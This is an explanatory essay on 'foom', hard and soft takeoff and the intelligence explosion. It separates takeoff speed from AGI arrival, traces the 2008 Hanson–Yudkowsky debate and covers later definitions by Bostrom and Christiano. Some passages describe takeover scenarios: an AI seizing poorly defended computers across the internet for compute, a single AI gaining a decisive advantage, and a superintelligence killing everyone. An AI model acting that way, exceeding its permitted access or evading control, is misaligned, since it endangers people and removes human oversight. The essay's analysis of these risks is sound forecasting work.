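# "Foom", "hard takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" in popular coverage of AI

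## What the words mean, and why speed and arrival date are separate questions

"Takeoff", "foom" and "intelligence explosion" refer to a possible period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, usually because AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about it in 1965, and a 2008 debate between the bloggers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson popularized "foom". Journalists now use all three terms. Much of the confusion around them comes from merging the question of when human-level AI will arrive with the question of how long the step from there to far superhuman AI will take.

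### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A takeoff is the transition from AGI to superintelligence. An abrupt takeoff (hours to months, depending on the author) is called a hard takeoff, or informally a foom, and one that takes years or longer is called a soft takeoff.

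Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems improving AI systems, with each generation helping to build the next. It is the usual explanation for why a takeoff would happen. "Intelligence explosion" was Good's term for what happens if that process keeps accelerating. "Singularity" is an older and looser term for a point beyond which technology changes too fast or too strangely for anyone to predict. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) arranges the three in a causal chain: RSI is the mechanism, the intelligence explosion is the process, and the singularity is the end state.

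The links between these terms are looser than the chain suggests, though it is a handy way to remember them. A hard takeoff does not require RSI, according to the introductory site AISafety.info, because human engineers might make a big enough jump on their own. RSI also does not have to be fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. So a company can truthfully report some RSI in its labs without reporting an intelligence explosion.

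"Singularity" also has an exact mathematical meaning. Let A measure AI capability, and suppose it grows at the rate dA/dt = kAʳ, where k sets the pace and r sets how strongly present capability feeds back into growth. Growth is exponential when r = 1, but when r is above 1, the curve has a singularity, a vertical asymptote where A reaches infinity at a finite time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to do this; the usual view is that the equation would stop describing the system before that point. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without a singularity, as when dA/dt = A log A.

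The equation also shows why speed and arrival date are separate questions. With r = 2, k = 1, A starting at 1 and time measured in years, capability doubles after six months, again three months later, and again six weeks after that. The curve goes vertical one year after the feedback loop starts, and the equation is the same whether that start is in 2028 or 2050.

People disagree about how to define the starting point, AGI. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces one definition, which refers to "industrial or military operations", to 1997. It traces another to OpenAI's 2018 charter, which required systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead compares AI systems with a well-educated adult, and scores GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. *Pathways to AGI* (2026)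 cites speculation that AGI may already have been reached from Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who compared Claude's coding with that of the company's top engineers.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between milestones that sound much the same.

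### Two questions, four combinations

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put the two questions side by side in February 2023. In a footnote to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that "AGI could happen soon or far in the future" and then, after a semicolon, that the takeoff from the first AGI to its more powerful successors could be slow or fast. The full wording is in the Alignment Forum's copy of the post, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman called the result a "two-by-two matrix". With illustrative dates, it looks like this:

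| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AGI soon** | AGI in 2028, superintelligence in 2036 | AGI in 2028, superintelligence a few months later |
| **AGI late** | AGI in 2050, superintelligence in 2070 | AGI in 2050, superintelligence three weeks later |

Some people hold the less obvious combinations. Altman reported that many at OpenAI thought "soon and slow" the safest of the four. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, who has long worked on AI forecasts, suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk also expect AGI very soon but expect it to transform the world only slowly. Writing about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario with very early dates, Sarma and colleagues say that reaching AGI soon does not imply that what follows will be discontinuous.

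A takeoff can be both late and fast without any exotic assumptions. A commenter under the forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* gives an example. Suppose that scaling up AI training is enough to reach superintelligence but takes an enormous amount of computation, and that the first transformative AI needs about a third of that amount. The first milestone would then take a long time to reach, and the second perhaps one more year. The commenter adds that "soon" and "late" depend on when the forecast is made. A prediction of a short takeoff ending before 2029 counts as early now but would have been "late and fast" in 2000.

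Forecaster A, in one corner of the table, expects AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2036. Forecaster B, in the opposite corner, expects AGI in 2050 and superintelligence three weeks later. B is the one who believes in a fast takeoff, because B expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take three weeks rather than eight years. But B also expects both milestones to arrive later than A does. A reader who takes "fast takeoff" to mean "soon" will wrongly attribute that belief to A.

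The true connection is an addition:

date of superintelligence = date of AGI + length of the takeoff

For A that is 2028 plus eight years, and for B it is 2050 plus three weeks. A headline with a date for superintelligence gives only the total. Suppose a third forecaster, C, expects AGI in December 2035 and superintelligence the following month. "Superintelligence by 2036" is an accurate headline for both A and C, yet governments would have eight years to react to human-level AI under A's forecast and only a few weeks under C's. If A later moves the date for superintelligence up to 2033, readers can't tell from the new date alone whether A now expects AGI sooner or a shorter takeoff.

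The length of a takeoff also depends on how its starting point, AGI, is defined. Suppose A is using a loose definition and would expect AGI in 2033 under a stricter one. Switching to the stricter definition shortens the takeoff from eight years to three, although A's expectations about the world haven't changed. Cotra thinks this happens in practice. In the Planned Obsolescence post, she notes that people with the shortest timelines tend to be forecasting a milder version of AGI, which exaggerates the length of the takeoff they expect.

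Some forecasters estimate speed and arrival date separately. On the forecasting site Metaculus, casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked only for the gap between a weak form of AGI and superintelligence. In late October 2025 the estimate was 32.6 months. A separate question put the arrival of that weak AGI at 27 September 2027. Together these suggest superintelligence in about June 2030, though only roughly, since medians do not strictly add and the two questions drew different crowds (332 forecasters and about 1,700). By July 2026 the site also had an estimate of 8 November 2030 for a stricter "general AI". Counting from that date to June 2030 would give a takeoff of minus five months. The forecasters need not have contradicted themselves, because the questions use different bars for AGI and the estimates come from different months, but the mismatch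 is a good reason to check which definition of AGI a takeoff estimate starts from.

### Separate questions can still have related answers

A person's views on the date and the speed may still be related. Several people have argued for a link, but they disagree about its direction.

Altman argued that an early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely because it leaves less of a "compute overhang", meaning existing computing power that a new method could use at once, causing capabilities to jump. He named easier coordination as a separate advantage of an early AGI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a reconstruction of the case by two people outside OpenAI, instead treats coordination as a second cause of a slow takeoff, since labs that can agree with one another can move through it more slowly. It also argues that time during a takeoff is more valuable than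 time before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems directly, so reaching AGI sooner can be worthwhile if the takeoff is longer. One commenter there objects that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. That seems right, though companies still have some influence over how large the overhang gets.

Cotra, by contrast, expects that if the takeoff is slow, AGI is probably further off too. But according to the post against the term "slow takeoff", if progress is smooth, AI starts helping with AI research early, and the later milestones come sooner.

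These last two claims can be reconciled. Someone who thinks AI progress is hard at every stage should expect both a late AGI and a long takeoff, as Cotra does. But for a given difficulty of building AGI, it arrives sooner if early systems already speed up research than if they are useless until the end. Either way, a forecaster's view of takeoff speed is at best weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, so a reporter who wants to know both has to ask about each.

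### Two misreadings

The date misreading is to take a claim about the speed of a takeoff as a claim about when AGI will arrive. People hear "fast takeoff" as "AGI is close" and "slow takeoff" as "AGI is a long way off". Insiders make this mistake too. In the forum post on "slow takeoff", the author first admits to having long heard the phrase in roughly this way, then predicts that policymakers would also misunderstand it.

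In the overnight misreading, "fast takeoff" means that superintelligence appears within hours or days of AGI. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of Altman's post, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, doubted that a slow takeoff was realistic, asking whether a computer that became an AGI would not become superintelligent "almost immediately, given its computing power". That is a possible view, and some researchers have defined a fast takeoff in minutes to days, but it is a misreading to attribute it to a researcher who meant something longer. Cotra's description of the classic "fast" view has vastly superhuman AI arriving within months of the full automation of AI research. Altman's post does not fit the overnight picture either, because it allows for a transition that starts slowly and goes "pretty quickly in the final stages".

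In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives at least a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human involvement will exist by the end of 2028. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the number is easy to turn into a headline. But the forecast covers only when that milestone will be reached, not whether superintelligence would follow in a week or in ten years.

Each kind of evidence about these misreadings has limits. Founding texts can show what an author meant by a word, but not how a reporter understood it decades later. Technical definitions can show what later researchers meant, but where they conflict, a reporter who seems to garble one may have followed another faithfully. Comparing a news article with its source can expose a misreading directly, though a handful of articles cannot show how common the error is or what readers took away. Glossaries show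 what an outlet tells its readers a term means, but because they are short, a missing distinction is weaker evidence than a wrong one. Reported forecasts can show whether a journalist attached a date to the right milestone, regardless of how accurate the forecast is (in surveys, according to Sarma and colleagues, the framing of a question alone can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years). Models and measurements are the only evidence here on how long a takeoff would last, and they cannot settle what anyone meant by "fast".

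## The founding texts, from Good in 1965 to the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008

I. J. Good made the argument for an intelligence explosion in a 1965 essay called "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Eliezer Yudkowsky retold it in a live debate in 2011. The transcript is in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book that collects the 2008 posts and their sequels. The argument is that an AI smarter than the people who built it would also be better than they are at designing AI. It would build a smarter AI, or reprogram parts of itself, and the result would be a still better designer. This would repeat until it reached what Good called "ultraintelligence" and people now call superintelligence.

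The argument doesn't specify how fast an intelligence explosion would be, although the word "explosion" suggests speed. Each generation could take ten years or ten minutes to design the next. The process doesn't strictly require AI either. Yudkowsky pointed out that people with brain implants could design better implants, though an AI rewriting its own code seemed likely to be the fastest version.

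### Vinge's hundred hours

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized "singularity" as a name for the arrival of smarter-than-human minds, mainly through a 1993 essay. According to Yudkowsky, the word first described a writer's problem. Vinge had tried to write a story about a man who became more intelligent through a link to a computer, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. In this sense, the word doesn't imply any particular speed.

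Vinge (2005) did attach speeds to the takeoff, in a talk for a conference called Accelerating Change. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may never agree on when it started or finished. A hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes without obvious warning. Vinge compared its warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and imagined it as the side effect of an innocent experiment or the climax of an arms race. He saw reasons to think a hard takeoff plausible and even likely, but found it very difficult to be optimistic about one.

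Vinge qualified the hundred hours with "perhaps" and gave no calculation, so the figure is best read as an illustration. He did, however, treat the speed of the transition separately from its date. He began by assuming that computing would keep improving exponentially for another few decades, and only later asked how long the transition would last. On that assumption, a hard takeoff would take about four days and happen some decades away, which puts it in the "late and fast" corner of Altman's table.

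In November 2008, when Robin Hanson seemed to credit Yudkowsky with the idea, Yudkowsky answered that Good had suggested the intelligence explosion, and said of hard takeoff too, "I am hardly its inventor." Hanson replied that earlier descriptions had been "pretty hand-wavy" by the standards of economists who study growth, and asked for the best available analysis. People were therefore already using the term before they had a detailed argument for it.

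### An AI that improves the thing doing the improving

Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, who worked on AI theory at what was then the Singularity Institute, held their debate in alternating blog posts in November and December 2008, after a first exchange in June. Yudkowsky's case starts from the observation that, historically, the process making improvements has mostly been separate from the thing being improved. Evolution produced cats, which did not change how evolution works, and human brains produced science, which has left the brain's wiring about where it was ten thousand years ago. Rare exceptions include sex, which changed natural selection itself by letting genes recombine.

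An AI that could rewrite its own code would break the pattern. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky imagines giving an AI what looks like an ordinary programming job, finding a better method of storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one in itself. It then has a better memory for its next job, which might be to find a better method of planning or of writing code.

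Yudkowsky illustrated the effect with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends each payment, the total return is $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, which is a straight line, y = mt. If the owner instead buys more bonds with each payment, the output feeds back into the input. The equation becomes dy/dt = my, and its solution is the exponential y = eᵐᵗ, or compound interest. (This is the case r = 1 in Ord's growth equation.) In Yudkowsky's view, human technology already grows roughly exponentially with unchanged brains behind it, so growth should be steeper than exponential once the technology improves the minds as well.

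Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could solve equations like these to forecast a real AI, and his conclusion in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) was qualitative. Self-improvement should either peter out, because each improvement produces too few further ones, or "go FOOM". For a smooth and moderate takeoff, improvements would have to get harder at just the right rate to offset the AI's growing skill, and Yudkowsky thought a system was unlikely to pass through so small a "keyhole".

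The model here is a nuclear chain reaction, where a difference of about a tenth of a percent in how many new neutrons each neutron produces can determine whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing. At an average of 0.9994 new neutrons, the reaction halves about every 1,155 generations, while at 1.0006 it doubles in about the same number.

The post describes other routes to a hard takeoff. An AI running on a thousand processors might calculate that its planned upgrades will take fifty years. If it then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents many more, it has more computing power for every later upgrade, and its slow progress may become runaway improvement. Processors also run at billions of steps per second, while neurons fire about a hundred times per second, so the first program to use existing hardware well might think very fast from the start. Yudkowsky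 expected the real foom to come when an AI understood the theory of AI as human researchers do.

A foom was also supposed to be local, in that one AI project would pull away from the rest of the world, including other AI projects. "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" gives the main reason, which is that AI systems would find it hard to share what they learn. Two AIs that see the same apple each form a concept of it in their own internal format, so neither can simply copy the other's thoughts, even if they run identical code. Copying is harder still if their designs differ. In 2008, AI developers could get data from one another but hardly ever got ready-made knowledge. Improvements would therefore stay in the system that made them and compound there. By 2011 Yudkowsky had borrowed a phrase for this picture, "a brain in a box in a basement".

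### From "weeks or hours" to two years

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", published on 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky defined "fast" as "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". His end point was an AI far smarter than anything else around, able to produce in a short time technology that would take people decades. "Hard Takeoff", published the next day, gives no duration.

Ten days later, in "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not depend on a foom taking a week and would still hold if it took two years. His reasoning was based on counting time in processor steps. A 2 GHz processor gets through roughly 10¹⁵ steps in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century. He argued that the range from a week to a century is narrow on that scale, and that there is no particular reason for an AI's progress to fall in the part of it that people would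 find comfortable.

Hanson remarked that if the AI became visible after one year of a two-year foom, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

The length of a takeoff also depended on how much of the run-up someone counted, so the same scenario could take a week or several years. In "What Core Argument?", Hanson took the claim to be that a single AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week, which he guessed meant more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth in capability, or some sixty doublings. Yudkowsky replied that such growth in a week sounded wrong except for the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. Before that, he expected it to take some number of years to push the AI up to the critical point, and then another two to six orders of magnitude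 of growth to reach nanotechnology. By the definition of takeoff used here, years spent getting an AI up to human level would affect the arrival date rather than the length of the takeoff.

Yudkowsky was wary of predicting when AI would arrive. In "The Weak Inside View", he recalled that he used to talk about when computers would match the hardware of the brain, but had decided that the exercise was silly. That left him with loose predictions such as "Things should speed up here". Hanson listed the points on which the two seemed to agree, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, although the rate of progress so far didn't strongly suggest the next few decades. But he pressed Yudkowsky to support two separate claims, that hand-coded AI would come soon and that it would take the form of one suddenly superpowerful machine.

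### Hanson's fast growth without a single winner

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky identified the main disagreement. Most critics of the foom scenario objected to the "fast" part, but Hanson objected to the "local" part.

Hanson had opened the November exchange with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, which finds a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself, uses the better tools to build still better ones, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

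The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had seen the importance of the technology before almost anyone else, understood many of its details and had a skilled team, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have saved it, because useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should do better.

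Engelbart's case shows that a head start and a self-improving set of tools are not enough. It's weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the tools would also do the thinking, because Engelbart's tools helped people who still had ordinary brains. Yudkowsky titled his reply "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive".

Hanson based his own forecast on the history of economic growth, which he saw as long periods at a steady rate with rare jumps to a much faster one. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted during the debate, Hanson counted perhaps four such jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Judging by the gaps between them, he thought the next jump was perhaps already overdue. It "would take a few years at most", after which the economy would double every week to every month.

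Hanson's rates, between one doubling a month and one a week, are far faster than current growth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2022) puts the present doubling time of world output at about 25 years. An economy that doubles every month is about 4,000 times larger after one year. At Hanson's rates, the sixty doublings that seemed implausible in a week would take between fourteen months and five years. The comparison is rough, since one figure is for a single AI and the other for a whole economy, but the lower end is within the two years that Yudkowsky was willing to allow for a foom.

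The two still disagreed about speed. Yudkowsky saw no reason why an AI that thought millions of times faster than people and rewrote its own code should be held to a doubling time of one month. He argued that trends such as Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, depended on engineers who thought at human speed, so it made little sense to extend them to a time when much faster minds had taken over. Hanson answered that economists had tested their ideas about growth for decades on many different cases, while Yudkowsky was relying on concepts he had devised himself. Hanson also doubted the feedback argument. He said that dozens of factors in real economies speed one another up, yet the result is usually still exponential growth, and that a foom would require a feedback loop far stronger than everything that dampens it.

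I think both criticisms are valid. Four past jumps give little basis for predicting the doubling time after a fifth, and Hanson put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. We can't tell from Yudkowsky's mechanism whether the feedback is strong enough.

Brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a particular human brain, was the AI scenario Hanson understood best and thought most likely to come first. In "Emulations Go Foom", he worked through the economics. Once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. One succeeds, probably no more than about a year ahead of its nearest rival. The first emulations are expensive, so the groups compete to make them cheaper, through a few large gains and many small ones. When emulations cost much less than a skilled worker's wage,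 somebody starts selling them. Emulations then speed up improvements to emulations and computer chips, so the world economy grows faster. Some investors make trillions, but nobody takes over the world.

Hanson expected a spread-out transition because information leaks out. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely, since the two groups could share very little. In 2011, Hanson wrote that farming spread about half through farmers taking new territory and half through neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. The first industrial regions gained even less of an advantage, because others could copy them and they needed a large economy around them.

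Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, objected that even emulations might produce a single winner. He argued that the leading project could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies of them. Ordinary cartels fall apart because their members want different things, but these copies would all start with the same aims. On this argument, locality depended on copying and cooperation as much as on how fast an AI could improve.

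Hanson put the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at below 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%. The two met again in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, to debate whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first farmers and industrialists had. Yudkowsky suggested "highly centralized" and "highly decentralized" as labels for the two sides. The debate presupposed an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky remembered the motion as being about "some undetermined point in the future".

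### The word "foom"

The earliest known use of "foom" for this idea is in the title of a Hanson post, "AI Go Foom". The debate book dates the post to 10 November 2008, which can't be right, because the post opens by quoting another from 18 November. The likely date is 19 November. Hanson was summarizing Yudkowsky's argument and did not explain the word, so one of them may well have used it earlier. Yudkowsky used it in a comment below the post, writing that the growth curve of a self-improving AI would be either flat or "FOOM", depending on whether the AI was past a threshold.

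People were already using "foom" in different senses. Yudkowsky's definition of 1 December required a foom to be local, but Hanson had already used the word in the title of his emulation post, in which many firms compete. Yudkowsky later described Hanson's view as a "collective FOOM" of AIs, their owners and the economy around them. He also complained about people who insisted that humanity was already going through a foom, on the grounds that farming and science are self-reinforcing too.

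"Foom" is a sound effect, and any phrase its letters supposedly stand for was invented later. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Hard Takeoff*, one reader asked whether it was an acronym, because the dictionary definition they had found, the sound of a muffled explosion, didn't seem to fit. Others explained that it was onomatopoeia, and one compared it to the way shaving foam expands.

Other readers questioned the timing. One asked how Yudkowsky could say that a foom might take an hour or a day but not six months if he could not make quantitative predictions. Yudkowsky compared the problem to predicting the path of an asteroid. An astronomer might not be able to predict the exact path but could still know that the asteroid would have to pass through a very small region of space to hit Earth. Similarly, he argued, an AI was unlikely to improve at a pace that happened to suit humans.

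The reader was not satisfied, and argued that progress would start out tied to human timescales, because people would do the early work on the AI, perhaps for many years, and even a very intelligent AI would depend for a while on the human economy for parts. The reader also took "hard takeoff" to mean a foom without warning, and pointed out that if nothing dramatic happened until an AI could rewrite an AI textbook, there might be years or decades of warning. Another reader asked when the timing was supposed to start, given that people had been using AI for fifty years.

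Another comment correctly pointed out that the compound-interest equation has no special value of m that separates a fast takeoff from a slow one, so it can't be used to predict speed until someone estimates m. Capability doubles in about fourteen years if m is 5% per year, and in about fourteen hours if m is 5% per hour. Yudkowsky's case for the faster figure has to rest on other grounds, chiefly the speed of computers, and it depends on the assumption that an AI would rarely have to wait for people, factories or experiments.

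### How later retellings changed the debate

Alexander followed the debate as a blog reader in 2008 and retold it in 2022. The retelling accurately reports that Yudkowsky expected a takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. But it describes Hanson as expecting "a gradual affair", with people inventing and improving technologies over decades or centuries.

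This has some basis, since Hanson did think that progress came mostly from small innovations. In "Is the City-ularity Near?", a 2010 parody about a theory of cities so brilliant that its owners take over the world, Hanson wrote that minds, like cities, "best improve gradually". Hanson also guessed that brain emulation was two to six decades away. But small steps and decades of waiting are compatible with a very fast transition once it starts, and Hanson had estimated that the transition would take a few years at most. Alexander also describes Paul Christiano, who later defended a slower takeoff, as having inherited Hanson's side of the argument. A reader who knows only this version would think the 2008 debate was simply about whether the transition would be fast or slow.

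Retellings of Yudkowsky's side have tended to drop the longer durations. Neither Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* nor LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* mentions a foom of two years. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the typical scenario as one in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in "days, weeks, maybe months", and *AI takeoff* gives a range that starts at minutes.

| Source | Term | How long it takes |
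| --- | --- | --- |
| Vinge, 2005 | Hard takeoff | Perhaps less than 100 hours |
| Yudkowsky, 1 December 2008 | Foom | Weeks or hours |
| Yudkowsky, 11 December 2008 | Foom | Possibly a week, but two years would do |
| Hanson, 2008 | New growth mode | A few years at most, then a doubling every week to month |
| LessWrong Wiki | Hard takeoff | Minutes, days or months |
| Byrnes | Foom | Days, weeks, maybe months |

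"Within hours or days" was therefore a real early meaning of "hard takeoff". Vinge's talk supports this definition, and Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" comes close to it. But the definition would misrepresent Hanson, and it would leave out the two-year foom that Yudkowsky accepted before the debate ended.

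## How researchers redefined fast and slow takeoff after 2014

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped most of the vocabulary of the foom debate and classified takeoffs by how long an AI takes to get from roughly human-level to "strong superintelligence", which is "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Matthew Barnett included these definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a list he compiled because people who argued for a "fast" or "slow" takeoff often meant something quite different from what he had assumed.

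Bostrom's labels don't separate the two sides of the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky's two-year foom and Hanson's transition of "a few years at most" would both be roughly moderate, while Vinge's hundred hours would be fast. The categories reflect how much time people would have to respond. In a slow takeoff, governments could react and developers could test each slightly stronger system before building the next. A fast takeoff would leave no time for either, so Bostrom thought it would matter more which project was ahead.

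Bostrom sets a high endpoint for takeoff. An AI could be a superintelligence in the usual sense and still fall short of humanity's combined ability, so the same events can count as a longer takeoff under his definition than under someone else's.

Bostrom also had a simple model of what sets the pace. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

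Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles and the difficulty halves, the system improves four times as fast. Bostrom expected the effort to grow once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and later, after a "crossover", because the AI would do most of the work of improving itself. He thought the difficulty would probably fall, since a project could buy more computers or let its AI read everything on the internet. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one.

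The guide disputed this argument, particularly the claim that the crossover would be close. For example, if Google made its search engine 10% faster to use and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time, which would barely speed up the next improvement. A commenter on the guide also asked why an AI would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. Developers have since trained language models on much of the web, long before the models could do most human work, so reading the internet is largely gone as a source of sudden progress.

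### Christiano's test

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead of elapsed time. In "Arguments about fast takeoff" and a longer essay, "Takeoff Speeds", he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period, and fast otherwise. The longer essay adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on.

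World output now grows by a little under 3% a year. Doubling it in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and doubling it in one year would require 100%. So in the "slow" scenario, the world economy grows more than six times as fast as it does today for a period, then even faster. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reproduces Christiano's comparison of the two scenarios with a warning that the slow one is "by no means" slow.

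The definition doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, so "slow" in this sense doesn't imply any particular number of years between the two. Someone who expects superintelligence a month after AGI could still expect a slow takeoff if they think weaker AI will already have doubled the economy over four years.

Christiano defined takeoff this way because he thought that people in the field disagreed mostly about what would happen before anyone built a powerful AGI. He expected weaker AI systems to have changed nearly everything by then, whereas he thought his opponents expected life to look much as it did in 2018, except that somebody would be about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

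Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a worse version of something is easier to build, and a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as a better one. He thought history strongly supported this argument, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line with him in a chat that was later published (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that it would have nearly as much effect. He argued that chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the human brain's "tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies will try to make their systems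 useful at every stage.

Yudkowsky also objected to measuring takeoff by world output. He expected regulation to keep useful AI out of much of the economy, so growth might stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone. Output would then have no four-year doubling, and it would have a one-year doubling only if it included whatever the AI built afterwards. Yudkowsky was willing to include that, which makes his scenario fast by Christiano's definition, but he complained that the wording did not convey his view. His objection was reasonable, because a definition based on world output works best for people who expect a recognizable economy to survive the takeoff.

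### When the slow takeoff comes first

Suppose that on path 1 world output doubles between the end of 2031 and the end of 2035, then doubles again in 2036. On path 2 it grows at an ordinary 3% a year until the end of 2045, then doubles in 2046. With output at the end of 2031 set to 100, the figures are:

| End of year | Path 1 | Path 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2031 | 100 | 100 |
| 2035 | 200 | 113 |
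| 2036 | 400 | 116 |
| 2045 | | 151 |
| 2046 | | 303 |

Path 1 is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because the four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, and path 2 is a fast takeoff. Yet path 1 transforms the world ten years earlier, and its economy is larger at the end of 2036 than path 2's is at the end of 2046. A reader who took "slow" to mean "late" would wrongly expect path 1 to come second.

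The paths are only an illustration, and moving path 1 to the 2060s would not change its label. But Christiano did think that slow takeoffs tended to bring changes forward, giving AI "a larger impact on the world, sooner". Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects of AI to come later, counting from today.

They were counting from different points. If two forecasters agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2045, the one who expects a slow takeoff must expect big changes to begin earlier than the other does. Yudkowsky replied that the two won't agree on 2045, because their beliefs about how AI improves affect both how fast a takeoff they expect and when they think superintelligence will become possible. On the graph he thought correct, the slow-takeoff curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and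 it peaks later.

The main argument on Christiano's side is that useful AI speeds up AI research. *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* (2022) sets it out, using "gradual" and "sudden" for Christiano's slow and fast. If AGI requires as much research as people would finish in 20 years without help from AI, it takes 20 years in a sudden takeoff, because AI is no help until the end. In a gradual takeoff, AI might be no help for five years, double the pace of research for the next five, and then raise it to five times the original pace. The first period produces 5 years' worth of progress, the second produces 10, and the remaining 5 take one year, so AGI arrives after 11 years. Useful AI also attracts money and frees people from other jobs to work on AI, which would shorten the wait further.

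Commenters found gaps in this argument. One noted that it assumes the same AGI date in both worlds, then moves the date earlier in the gradual world. If both worlds instead reach a halfway point at the same time, the gradual world may take longer to get from there to AGI, and its head start may not make up for that. Another said that extra money brings AGI no closer if the field already has all the investment it can use. AI does help research, and the claim is plausible as a tendency, but the claim doesn't follow from the definition of a gradual takeoff.

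A third commenter raised the case of AGI arriving tomorrow, which could only be a sudden takeoff because the economy would have no time to double over four years first. The reply was that AGI must be much easier to build in that world, so the comparison doesn't hold difficulty fixed. That answers the objection, but it also means that under Christiano's definition the very earliest takeoffs almost have to be fast, even though slow takeoffs tend to come earlier when the difficulty is fixed.

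### Gradual technology, sudden growth

A takeoff can also count as fast under Christiano's test when the technology develops gradually. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. If the AI-driven part starts out tiny, even steady growth in it hardly shows in the total until shortly before it overtakes the rest.

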